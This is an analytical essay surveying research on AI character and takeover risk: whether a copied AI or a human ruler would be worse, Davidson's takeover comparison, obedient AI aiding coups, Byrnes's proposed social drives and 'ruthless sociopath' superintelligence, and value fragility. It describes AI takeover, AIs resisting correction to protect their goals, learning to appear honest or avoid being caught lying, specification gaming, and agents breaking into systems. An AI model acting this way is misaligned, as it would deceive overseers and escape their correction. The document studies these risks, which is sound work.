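Now suppose a developer builds one AI with a character drawn at random from the human population and runs a million copies of it. There is a 98.8% chance that no copy has the trait and a 1.2% chance that all million do. The expected number of copies with the trait is still 12,000, but the standard deviation is now about 109,000, a thousand times larger.

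The harm callous people do depends on how many others are around to restrain them. If harm rose in proportion to the number of callous agents, both cases would be equally bad on average. But a bad copy would have only other bad copies around it, so people would have to restrain it, and a powerful agent is by definition one that people can't readily stop.

The 1.2% figure depends on the assumption that the AI's character is a random draw from human ones. Developers don't choose a character at random, and training could make a fault much less or much more likely, or produce a character that no human has. Copies of the AI may behave differently when users give them different instructions, but they share most of the faults in their common design, however likely those faults were to begin with.

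Psychopathy may also be the wrong trait to count. In Bendahan's experiment, most of the leaders who had said they wouldn't hurt their followers hurt them after gaining power. If a third of decent people would abuse power that nobody could take away, then an AI copied from a randomly chosen decent person would have a one in three chance of being an abuser, and every copy of that AI would be one too.

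Running several different designs would help somewhat. With five independent designs, the chance that at least one has the trait rises to 1 − 0.988⁵, or 5.9%, but the chance that most of them have it falls to about 1 in 59,000. Trouble would occur more often, but there would nearly always be a majority without the trait to contain it. Real designs are less independent because rival companies train on much of the same text with similar methods, so a fault in one model may well be present in the others.

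### How selection changes the odds

People who hold great power are seldom a random draw either. Let p be the share of people with a trait, and f the number of times likelier they are to seize power than people without it. By Bayes' theorem, their share among those who seize power is

fp / (fp + 1 − p)

With p at 1.2% and f at 20, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.988), or about 20%. For example, suppose that, given an opportunity, 1 in 10,000 people without the trait would seize power and 20 in 10,000 people with it would. In a population of a million, about 99 people without the trait and 24 with it would seize power.

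| Times likelier to seize power (f) | Share of those who seize power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 19.5% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 55% |

The result also depends on the starting rate, p. If f stays at 20, the result is 11% when p is 0.6% and 49% when p is 4.5%. Even when f is 20 and p is 1.2%, four out of five people who seize power don't have the trait, and almost no one who has it ever seizes power.

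Nobody has measured f. Pooled psychopathy rates are 12.9% among staff of organisations and 1.9% in community samples, which would imply that f is about 8 if selection explained the whole gap. But the workplace rate rests on little data, and getting a job is very different from seizing a country.

### Dark traits among rulers

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that malevolent people often rise to power. By "malevolent" they mean people with very high levels of at least some of the dark triad traits or of sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering). They give the example of Stalin, who turned on his friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. They say only that such people might be overrepresented among leaders in general.

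One reason to expect this is that people with these traits tend to want power more. Another is that where politics is violent, a rival who won't betray or murder anyone is at a disadvantage. The most dangerous people may also be hard to spot, because they are callous and manipulative but control their impulses well. Hare's checklist gives points for impulsiveness, so it may miss them. Experienced politicians can miss them too. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill as saying "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin" just after he remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler.

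How a society chooses its rulers should change f. Althaus and Baumann point out that rulers chosen by lottery or heredity are as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, so f would be 1. Fierce competition may raise f, and careful selection could bring it below 1. An AI whose character was drawn at random would be like a hereditary monarch in this respect, although it might never die. Training is also a form of selection, and Althaus and Baumann warn that if manipulation or threats helped an AI succeed in training, it could acquire something like malevolence without anyone intending it.

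They acknowledge a weakness in their historical evidence. We look for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and may overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. They also think extremist ideologies have probably mattered more than any leader's personality. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, so personality seems to have mattered too.

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) reports ratings by more than 1,800 scholars of 157 politicians who stood in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. Nai and Toros classed 14 of the politicians, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump, as having autocratic tendencies. These 14 scored higher than the others on all three dark traits, even when the comparison covered only right-wing politicians. However, an average of about six scholars rated each politician, and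 they did so from a distance. The conduct that gets a politician called a strongman, such as threatening opponents, is also likely to make a scholar rate him as callous.

Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians and found that 80% relied at least partly on outside observers. The observers' politics can make a large difference. In one set of American surveys, strong Democrats rated Trump's Machiavellianism at 6.5 on average, while strong Republicans rated it at 3.8. When 1,632 candidates in German state elections described themselves, they reported only moderate levels of dark traits, but people with those traits have good reason to lie about them, especially when running for office.

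The review also describes an analysis of international elections in which candidates whom experts rated one point higher on psychopathy won about 6% more of the vote. If that holds up, even fair elections may favour the trait slightly. None of these studies gives a rate comparable to the 1.2% for the general population, so the evidence suggests that f is above 1 for autocrats, but we can't tell whether it is 3 or 50.

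### An AI that takes over, compared with a person who does

The same kind of selection applies to AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, compares an AI that seizes control of the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. Davidson leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse, but he presents the note as rough work.

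Davidson first compares an AI with a randomly chosen human, and he expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and people still benefit from selfishness during their own lives. Developers reward an AI for appearing helpful and kind, and they can watch what it does, and to some extent what it thinks, far more closely than anyone can watch a person. Davidson thought the AI systems of early 2025 were already nicer than people, but the OpenAI agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which makes the claim harder to accept for newer systems.

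The right comparison for a takeover is between the kind of AI that would seize power and the kind of person who would, not between a random AI and a random person. Davidson draws two curves showing how good the values of each might be. The AI curve has the better average but is much wider, because we know a fair amount about how human values vary and very little about what a future AI's values will be. He then supposes that only agents below some low threshold of goodness would seize power.

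The numbers in this table are invented, and both curves are assumed to be bell-shaped. An average person scores 0, higher scores are better, and anyone below −2 would seize power given the chance.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share below −2 | Average score of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, if they vary little | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AI | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |
| People, if they vary a lot | 0 | 3 | 25% | −3.8 |

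The average AI is better than the average person. But if people vary little, the AIs that would seize power are worse than the people who would, whereas if people vary as much as AIs do, those AIs are better. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the worst few per cent of each group, which we know least about.

Davidson then says that whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects the law and other people's freedom while pursuing them. The line is therefore not quite the right way to think about the risk. An AI that sincerely wanted to end disease, but had no scruples about how, would take over a country's hospitals if that saved more lives, even though its goal is excellent.

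An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI wasn't corrigible, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. The strength of the evidence about its goals depends on why corrigibility failed. If the developers were careless, they probably got the AI's values wrong too. But corrigibility may be difficult in its own right, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being changed. Careful developers could then give the AI good values and still fail to make it accept correction.

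Davidson also doubts that an AI's goals would be very alien, because he thinks humans and AI systems naturally settle on many of the same concepts. He takes seriously the possibility that an AI's values would shift as it learned more, but notes that human values have shifted for the same reason and probably would again.

On the human side, he expects anyone who seized the world to be a self-obsessed person with dark triad traits. The note's original version called such people "likely dark triad", but the revised summary says only that they are more likely to have the traits. The softer wording is easier to defend because, in the calculation above, people with psychopathy were still a minority of those who seize power even with a factor of 20, although the dark triad includes two other traits.

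Sadism and revenge count most heavily against people. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips might kill everyone to get the metal, but it would gain nothing by making them suffer first. A human ruler might torture old enemies for decades because he enjoyed it. Davidson sees some hope in the fact that ruthless people often hurt others to get something, since someone who already had everything would have less reason to do so. But this does not apply to someone who enjoys hurting others.

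He also expects an AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats from rivals. A human ruler willing to take an AI's advice could avoid many of the same mistakes.

### Objections to the comparison

Davidson raises an important objection to his own optimism, which is based on systems trained largely to be helpful, harmless and honest. He expected future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks, such as fixing software, where a program checks the result and nobody considers whether the AI was kind. This training would reward drives such as making progress every minute, doing nothing unnecessary and disliking the sight of a clock that shows the work is late. An AI with only those drives might run the world very efficiently and produce almost nothing that people value.

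He thinks some training in kindness would remain, but its share would vary by industry. An AI carer would get a lot of it and an AI that plans deliveries very little. As a partial remedy, he suggests training AI programmers in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and occasionally checking how the AIs treat them.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that he thinks its argument is right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it turns out to be hard. He expected training that rewards results to make it hard, and said this would affect both the chance of an AI takeover and how bad one would be. If he is right, the AI curve moves to the left as well as getting wider, and Davidson's conclusion may not hold.

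Other readers disagreed about whether the resulting goals would be alien. One pointed out that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. A system meant to find tumours, for instance, may learn to look for rulers, because doctors often put a ruler beside a tumour when they photograph it. Another replied that this is evidence of wrong goals, not incomprehensible ones, since "ruler" is an ordinary human concept. The first reader accepted this and said he expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but had no strong evidence for it. The second reader's reply helps Davidson less than it might seem to, because a world run for the sake of rulers would be worthless even though its goal is easy to understand.

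The same critic argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to end in human extinction, because hardly any capable person wants everyone dead, and most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. A sceptic replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that with advanced AI, a man like Hitler could kill more than 95% of humanity and replace them with artificial admirers. The critic answered that this would still differ from extinction, because the survivors might one day build something better.

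If the critic is right, making an AI more human-like has a drawback as well as a benefit. An AI that wanted company or admiration would have a reason to keep people alive, but if it could also feel spite, it would have a reason to torment them. Someone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome should prefer the human-like AI, but someone who fears endless torture more might not.

Several readers doubted that AI systems are really nice in the first place. Training rewards good behaviour whatever its motive, so an AI with different goals would behave just as well until it could take over, which is the King Lear problem again. One reader answered that if an AI plays a kind character in every relevant situation, there is no useful difference between playing the part and being kind. That is reasonable for situations in which people have observed the AI, but nobody has observed how an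 AI behaves when it rules the world.

Another comment supports Davidson. Someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world where alignment barely failed with one where it barely succeeded. An AI that developers almost managed to align would probably keep some human values, and would be better than the average AI that takes over. By the same reasoning, though, preventing an AI takeover would do less good than it seems if it handed the same power to a dictator.

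### Obedient AI and the people who command it

Making an AI do what people want is the usual proposal for preventing an AI takeover, but it could make a human takeover easier, because an AI that follows orders is more useful to someone planning a coup than one with its own goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this tradeoff for AI agents that are far better than people at practically every intellectual task. Such an agent may take power from humanity if it is misaligned, and if it is aligned, whoever it obeys may use it to subjugate everyone else.

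The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the danger depends on whose goals the AI adopts. If it were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders for it to ignore. The danger also depends on whether the AI adopts people's goals once or keeps updating them as people change their minds. An AI that updates its goals is more useful to a tyrant, since he can revise his plans, while one that doesn't is more likely to end up with goals that no longer match anyone's.

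Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current techniques probably do involve a tradeoff in practice. Developers commonly have people rate an AI's answers and then train it to give the kind they prefer. This makes the AI more helpful and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts, and a little further training can remove them. The same technique can also teach an AI to serve the goals of whoever owns it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusion is speculative and covers only a few techniques in a fast-changing field.

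Their argument exposes a weakness in corrigibility. Even if a corrigible AI refused to shoot civilians, anyone with the authority to correct its goals could also remove the refusal. An AI that resisted such changes would be much harder for a tyrant to use, but it would be just as hard for its developers to repair if they had given it the wrong goals.

Combining the two calculations shows what is at stake, though again only as an illustration. If a sovereign AI's character were a random draw from human ones, it would have a 1.2% chance of being psychopathic. If the AI were perfectly obedient, its controller's character would matter instead. If the controller seized power and f is 20, the chance that the controller is psychopathic is about 20%. If voters chose the controller and can remove them, the chance may be much lower, and a mistake is easier to correct. The safety of an obedient AI therefore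 depends largely on how people choose who commands it.

Some measures should reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before a model is released, and making companies liable for harm. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is harder to judge. It lets independent researchers look for faults and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also lets anyone retrain the model for their own purposes.

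Althaus and Baumann mention that a jury or a parliament could oversee an AI instead of one person, and suggest screening its members for malevolent traits. Having many members helps even without screening. If a majority of a twelve-member jury had to approve every change to an AI's goals, and each member independently had a 20% chance of being psychopathic, psychopathic members would form a majority in only about one jury in 256. But people who seize power together choose one another, and a jury that a coup leader filled with men like himself would be little safer than the leader alone.

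## The case for building human social drives into AI

Some researchers want to find out what makes kind people kind and build that into an AI without copying the rest of a person. Giving an AI a character drawn at random from human ones would be risky. Developers could instead make an AI perfectly obedient, but then it would be only as safe as whoever commanded it.

Proponents' main evidence is that kind people exist. Humans are the only general intelligences we know of that often care about others, including children, friends and sometimes strangers. This shows that a thinking system can care about others. Something in human brains or upbringings must produce that caring, and we can study it.

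### Learning from kind people

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made this argument in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022). Alignment researchers worry, for example, that an AI trained with rewards will end up caring only about the rewards. People learn from something like rewards too, yet most parents would refuse a drug that made them blissfully happy and indifferent to their children. Turner and Pope think researchers should find out how people come to care about things other than reward before concluding that machines can't.

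A critic on LessWrong objected that it is naive to expect empathy from AI, because AI won't evolve under the pressures that made people social. The reply was that, by the same reasoning, planes couldn't fly, since they didn't evolve either. That seems right, because an engineer building social motives into AI needs to know how those motives work, rather than why people evolved them.

A harder worry to answer is that even kind people aren't kind enough to trust with a superintelligence's power. Pope replied that no bird can lift a ton, but machines that use the same aerodynamics can. He was also encouraged by how much people differ in kindness. Choosing the kindest of n people is like keeping the kinder half log₂(n) times in a row, or about ten times for 1,000 people. If so little selection makes so much difference, whatever produces kindness could perhaps produce much more of it.

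We may not be able to increase kindness as far as we need. The tallest man in 1,000 is about 20 centimetres above average, but nobody could breed men ten metres tall. We also can't tell from ordinary life what the kindest person in 1,000 would do with unchecked power. Still, the argument is a good reason to study human social drives. The discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022) includes the related point that plans for people to supervise AI rely on our trusting some people, so we should try to work out why we can.

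### How Byrnes thinks social motives work

Byrnes has gone further than most in trying to explain how human social drives work. He assumes that somebody builds an AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, through reinforcement learning, so it becomes more likely to repeat whatever has led to reward. Reward here means a signal, like the ones that eating cheese sets off in a hungry mouse's brain, not the cheese itself.

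In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch during life, including the cortex, and a part whose circuits are specified by genes, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part issues rewards. If a thought regularly comes just before a reward, the person starts to want the thing they were thinking of, and if the rewards stop, the desire fades. He argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that even the desire for justice comes directly or indirectly from such rewards. If so, the programmer who writes an AI's reward function has great influence over what it comes to want.

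Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special drive and arises naturally in a brain that learns to predict its own rewards. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He points out that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Seeing somebody else stub a toe might make you wince at first, but without a dedicated drive you would soon learn that it doesn't hurt you. If Byrnes is right, developers would have to build empathy into an AI, whereas on Millidge's view it might develop on its own.

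*Social drives 1* (2025) proposes that one brain circuit produces four kinds of social reward, sorted by whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you enjoy their pleasure and suffer at their distress | Approval Reward: you enjoy their good opinion and suffer at their bad one |
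| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy picking a fight with them |

A simplified formula, which is not Byrnes's own, shows how one circuit could do all this:

R = f × a × e

Here R is your reward, e is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, a is how important they seem to you at that moment, and f runs from 1 for a close friend to −1 for an enemy. Suppose someone is in pain and e is −5. If f is 0.8 and a is 1, R is −4 and you want the pain to stop. If f is −0.6 and a is still 1, R is +3 and you enjoy their pain. If f is 0.8 but a is only 0.01, R is −0.04 and you hardly notice the pain.

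The circuit also has to work when nobody else is in the room. Byrnes compares this to a fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, closing your eyes would end the discomfort. He thinks the brain learns to treat the thought of a nearby spider much like the sight of one, and the thought of a friend much like the friend's presence. That would explain why people grieve over bad news from abroad and blush at something they did when alone.

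Most of this is a hypothesis. As Byrnes says in the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), nobody has yet identified the cells he thinks distinguish friends from enemies. He infers that they exist partly by analogy with hunger, where one group of cells is active when an animal is hungry, another is active when it is full, and each suppresses the other. An engineer could still use the scheme if it were wrong about the brain, but human experience would then support it much less.

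### What the friendly drives do, alone and together

Sympathy Reward is the obvious drive to copy, but it would be dangerous alone. Someone driven only by sympathy would have a reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, whatever the friend wanted. They might also help a person crying in front of them at the expense of someone out of sight. Byrnes expects that a superintelligence with the same motive would strap people to tables and put them on heroin drips.

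Approval Reward counteracts this in people. Most of us don't drug our friends, because they would hate it and we would be ashamed. According to Byrnes, this drive makes people respect others' wishes and take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching. It also makes them seek status and tend to dodge blame, so it would have both good and bad effects in an AI.

He doesn't think ordinary training would produce the same pride. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. The robot would learn to want to be seen following the rules, which is compatible with breaking them in private. But Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts as well as their behaviour. If your friends would despise you for wanting to cheat, wanting to cheat feels bad before you do anything. To copy this,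 programmers would need a reward function that responds to the AI's thoughts.

Approval Reward might also make an AI easier to correct. People resist brainwashing, as Carlsmith says, but Byrnes points out that they are usually comfortable with their values changing over the years. He thinks this is because they want to have the desires their friends and heroes would admire, and those can change. Normal people also try to help differently when they learn that someone hates the way they are helping. But people welcome new values from those they admire and call the same process indoctrination when it comes from anyone else, so an AI like this might accept correction only from people it looked up to.

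Byrnes argues that some balance between the two drives should work. Sympathy overrides everything else when it is extremely strong and does nothing when it is extremely weak, so at some strengths in between it should matter without taking over. This is plausible, but a programmer couldn't use it to choose a particular strength, and an AI that was safe at one level of ability might need a different setting at the next.

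Much also depends on what the AI takes pride in. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admires like it, or he may have loved wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then felt proud to be like them. An AI that took its pride from a supervisor called Hugh would be like Bob in the first case. Hugh might reward honesty on some occasions and flattery on others, so the rewards would have only his approval in common. Byrnes fears that the AI would learn to seem honest, because that is easier to learn than honesty.

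He would therefore rather start with a desire, giving the AI a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He hopes this would grow into pride in finding the truth and telling it to others, as he thinks it did in him. This approach may be the "certain kind of setup" in which he thinks virtue could survive great power. He admits the plan looks convoluted and that he may like it partly because it resembles his own temperament. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says the whole scenario would probably still end in human extinction.

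### Leaving out the hostile drives

Byrnes would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward because an AI doesn't need to enjoy anyone's suffering or look for fights. In the simplified formula, this means never letting f fall below zero. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, altruism and hostility to outsiders could survive only together, but a programmer could build in altruism without the hostility, because an AI's traits don't have to survive war. If Byrnes has the circuit right, the hostile drives are the friendly ones with a sign reversed, which would be easy to change in software.

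However, hostility has a use in human societies. A reader of *Social drives 2* asked why people who only want approval would punish rule-breakers, since the first person to do so would have had no reason to expect approval. In reply, Byrnes imagined two sisters, Alice and Beth, whose parents will buy only one kind of food for dinner. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi, so Alice starts to see Beth as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry about things they care about. If Carol later wants to impress Doris, who values honesty, she can get angry at a liar.

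Some of the anger that keeps people honest draws on the hostile drives, and an AI without them might be less inclined to punish cheats. That is probably no loss, since courts already do that. The more worrying part of Byrnes's reply is that Carol can behave angrily without feeling much anger. An AI that wanted Doris's approval could do the same. If the people it admired hated some group, it might persecute that group even without any hostile drive.

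Keeping f at zero or above also doesn't prevent indifference. The policemen at Józefów could shoot the villagers without enjoying their suffering, as long as that suffering hardly mattered to them.

### Who counts

An AI with social drives might care about too few kinds of being, or too many. Byrnes calls this the problem of getting the right "moral circle". If the circle is too small, the AI could treat people as most of us treat bacteria, and if it is too large, the AI could spend money on the welfare of teddy bears instead of children.

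People seem to have inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, which shape whom we sympathise with. They reliably lead us to sympathise with family members and not with bacteria, but people disagree about flies. Programmers could build similar detectors into AI, but the detectors would make similar mistakes. They would respond to a cartoon character with big eyes and miss a famine victim who appeared only as a number in a spreadsheet.

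Byrnes lists five ways for human sympathy to fail. If you aren't paying attention to someone, or you see them as a kind of object, the calculation in the formula never starts. If you see them as an enemy, f is negative. If you see them as unimportant, a is small. If you mistakenly believe they are doing fine, e is wrong.

Sympathy can itself cause these failures. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to watch, so you can feel better by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that they brought it on themselves. Byrnes finds it less puzzling that people look away from a suffering friend than that they ever pay attention. He suggests they do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate. Making an AI's sympathy stronger could backfire by giving it a stronger motive to find reasons why the victims didn't count.

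The opposite error, caring about too many beings, is harder to identify because nobody can say exactly when an AI has made it without first settling which beings can suffer. Byrnes's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 tried to protect the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes thinks Lemoine was mistaken but has no opinion on whether insects have feelings.

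His gut feeling is that programmers should tune the AI to care about people, and let animals benefit to the extent that people want them to. The AI would then have little reason of its own to object to factory farming. He also suggests that programmers could use image-recognition software to choose whose approval the AI wants, which parents can't do with their teenagers. This is a safeguard if the programmers choose well, but someone planning a coup would make the AI want his own approval.

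For any of this to work, the reward function must recognise what people are feeling. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch many videos of people and then searching inside it for the concepts of emotion it has formed. He notes that we don't have a full account of human emotions to check those concepts against.

### What psychopathy adds

People with psychopathy are evidence that intelligence doesn't bring kindness by itself. In the talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes uses high-functioning "sociopaths" (roughly, people with psychopathy) to argue that an AI could run brain-like algorithms without any compassion. He adds that such an AI would be easier to build than a compassionate one, because programmers would have to add the compassion.

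Psychopathy involves more than a lack of sympathy. Drayton and colleagues (2018) showed 106 men in a high-security prison pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. Some dots were behind the figure, so it could see fewer than the men could. Most people are slower to report how many dots they see when the figure sees a different number, because they can't help taking in its point of view. Men with higher scores on Hare's psychopathy checklist were slowed less by this difference. They could still work out what the figure saw when asked, but they seemed to do it less automatically.

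James Blair and colleagues found in 2004 that people with psychopathy were worse at learning to avoid choices that lost them points in a computer game. This could mean that they learn poorly from punishment. Byrnes prefers the explanation that they mind punishment less, as some people don't mind scary films, and he objects to calling every such difference a deficit.

These differences weaken the comparison with AI, since removing sympathy from a mind would not necessarily produce anything like a person with psychopathy. But they don't make an AI without sympathy any safer. Impulsiveness and boredom get many people with psychopathy into trouble before they can do greater harm. Byrnes attributes these traits to unusually low bodily arousal, which there is no reason to expect in an AI, so an AI could be both callous and patient.

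Some people on LessWrong believe that more intelligent minds tend toward better values. One commenter pointed to research linking antisocial personality disorder to lower scores on non-verbal intelligence tests. Even if the link is real, it describes a tendency among people, who share most of their genes and much of their upbringing. A few people who are both brilliant and callous are enough to show that the two traits can coexist.

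If kindness doesn't come with intelligence, most people must have it for some other reason. Byrnes argues that it makes up for poor planning. A perfect planner could get every selfish benefit of being liked by pretending to care when that helped and stopping when it didn't. People plan badly, especially when young, so our ancestors did better if they really wanted others to like them. Pain also makes up for poor planning, since people who can't feel it often injure themselves even though they know the danger. An AI that planned much better than we do would not need to care about anyone to get what it wanted from them.

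### Ruthless by default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that unless somebody invents a way to prevent it, artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it, and won't care who lives or dies. Such an ASI would be far more extreme than most people with psychopathy.

Byrnes argues that an AI that can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new science, can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. Or it may imitate people, by predicting what a skilled person would do and then doing it.

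An AI that searches for ways to reach an outcome will use any that works, however ruthless, unless someone designs it not to. The AI company DeepMind described an example in 2020. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the red block's underside, but the robot just flipped the block over. Byrnes says that, in the same way, an AI taught that lying is bad will in effect learn that getting caught lying is bad.

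Imitation is safer, because most of the people the AI imitates aren't ruthless. Byrnes believes language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and he doesn't expect today's models to be sociopaths. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already done.

To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans started with no textbooks and invented writing, science and industry. To do something similar, the models would have to keep retraining themselves on their own discoveries and would need some way to tell good ideas from bad ones. He thinks the test would have to be whether an idea helps achieve a goal. As centuries of goal-driven learning accumulated, what the models had learned from people would matter less and less.

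Writing in February 2026, Byrnes expected a different kind of AI to reach superintelligence and language models never to do so. His conclusion doesn't depend on that forecast, because he expects language models to become ruthless on the way if they do reach superintelligence.

Optimists reply that language models already imitate social motives, so developers don't have to build those motives from scratch. Byrnes accepts that the models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Pessimists think this behaviour is fake or will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right. One reader pointed out that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which makes it less certain that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation and brings the models closer to the kind of AI Byrnes fears.

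Another commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could keep a model's character intact by continuing to train that character while the model learned. Suppose, for illustration, that the original human writing counts as one unit of training and each century in the box adds another. After 99 centuries, human writing makes up 1% of the total. But if developers reserve a tenth of every new unit for training in good character, that share doesn't shrink. It might still have less than a tenth of the influence, especially if bad character earned more reward than good character in the rest of the training.

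The same commenter noted that people interpret what they learn through the values they already have. A doctor who finds a profitable way to overcharge patients may reject it and become more committed to honesty. This is a good answer to the claim that goal-driven learning must erode all other values. But Byrnes would say that the doctor has social drives that keep renewing those values, and the optimists have yet to show that a language model has anything that would renew its values in the same way.

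### Serving human values without human drives

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes that an AI should serve the values people share without having a human character or any self-interest. He compares such an AI to a beaver's dam, which exists for the beaver's benefit and has no interests of its own. Evolution couldn't produce a creature that lived entirely for an unrelated species, because relatives that looked after themselves would leave more offspring, but engineers don't face that limit.

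Dearnaley's proposal is an alternative to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more and had thought longer. He finds this too vague, since nobody can be sure the process would arrive at a single answer. He would define human values as the preferences people evolved, from a liking for flowers to a sense of fairness, and have AI systems study them as a branch of biology.

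These shared preferences are what mathematicians call a partial ordering, because they rank some pairs of outcomes but not others. For example, nearly everyone prefers both a free society (A) and a close-knit society (B) to human extinction (C), but people disagree about whether A or B is better. Of the six ways to rank the three, only A > B > C and B > A > C fit the shared preferences. An AI with either ranking would keep us alive, but the shared preferences wouldn't determine which society it should build, and much of politics is about choices like that.

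Some evolved preferences, such as a taste for sugar that leads to diabetes, also harm us. Dearnaley admits that evolutionary theory doesn't determine whether an AI should respect the taste or the wish to stay healthy. For such cases he goes back to something like Yudkowsky's proposal and would have the AI discuss with us what we would want if we knew more.

One reader's main objection was that people evolved to care about their own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to count the whole species as one tribe, along with its pets. The reader answered that technologically advanced tribes are destroying one another right now. Dearnaley's argument for caring about everyone relies on reasoning about our situation, not on our evolved preferences. His definition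 therefore leaves the most important question, whose interests count, partly to the kind of reflection he wanted to avoid.

Other readers disliked his conclusion that such an AI would deserve no moral consideration. He thinks a properly aligned AI would refuse any rights we offered, like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that wants diners to eat it. One reader said that the suffering of any sentient being matters, whatever role evolution plays. Byrnes's approach makes this issue more pressing, because an AI that could feel pride and distress would be a more obvious candidate for moral concern.

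Dearnaley also says little in his proposal about how to create an AI that wants to serve us. He assumes developers already have one that is nearly aligned and willing to learn the rest. Byrnes doesn't know how to give the kind of AI he studies such a complicated goal. Because of instrumental convergence, even an AI with no selfish aims would have a reason to protect itself.

The critic who called evolved values tribal nevertheless agreed with Dearnaley that training has one advantage. Because it resembles animal breeding more than natural selection, developers can select for an AI more helpful and self-sacrificing than any human. But selection can also bring unwanted traits along with the chosen one. Pugs were bred for their flat faces, and as a result they struggle to breathe. Similarly, developers who select an AI for appearing selfless may get one that is good at appearing selfless without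 being so.

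## Whether human values stay good when pursued without limit

Even if developers managed to give an AI human kindness without human cruelty, its values would differ a little from yours or mine, as any two people's do, and a superintelligence could pursue its values much further than a person could. Value fragility is the claim that pursuing slightly wrong values to an extreme destroys nearly everything of worth. If it is true, a sovereign AI would need exactly the right values, and it isn't obvious that any human has them.

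### How small differences grow

Two people can agree on nearly every ordinary choice and still want opposite things for the universe. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. In this table of invented numbers, classical utilitarians score an option by pleasure minus suffering, and negative utilitarians score it by suffering alone.

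| Option | Pleasure | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Cure a painful disease | 105 | 40 | 65 | −40 |
| Fill the galaxy with blissful minds | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 | −100 |
| End all life painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the first two options are possible, both utilitarians choose the cure. If all four are possible, the classical utilitarian would fill the galaxy and the negative utilitarian would end all life, and each ranks the other's choice last.

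Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to the trains around San Francisco. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but then the red line runs to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Everyday morality is like the shared stretch, where utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor.

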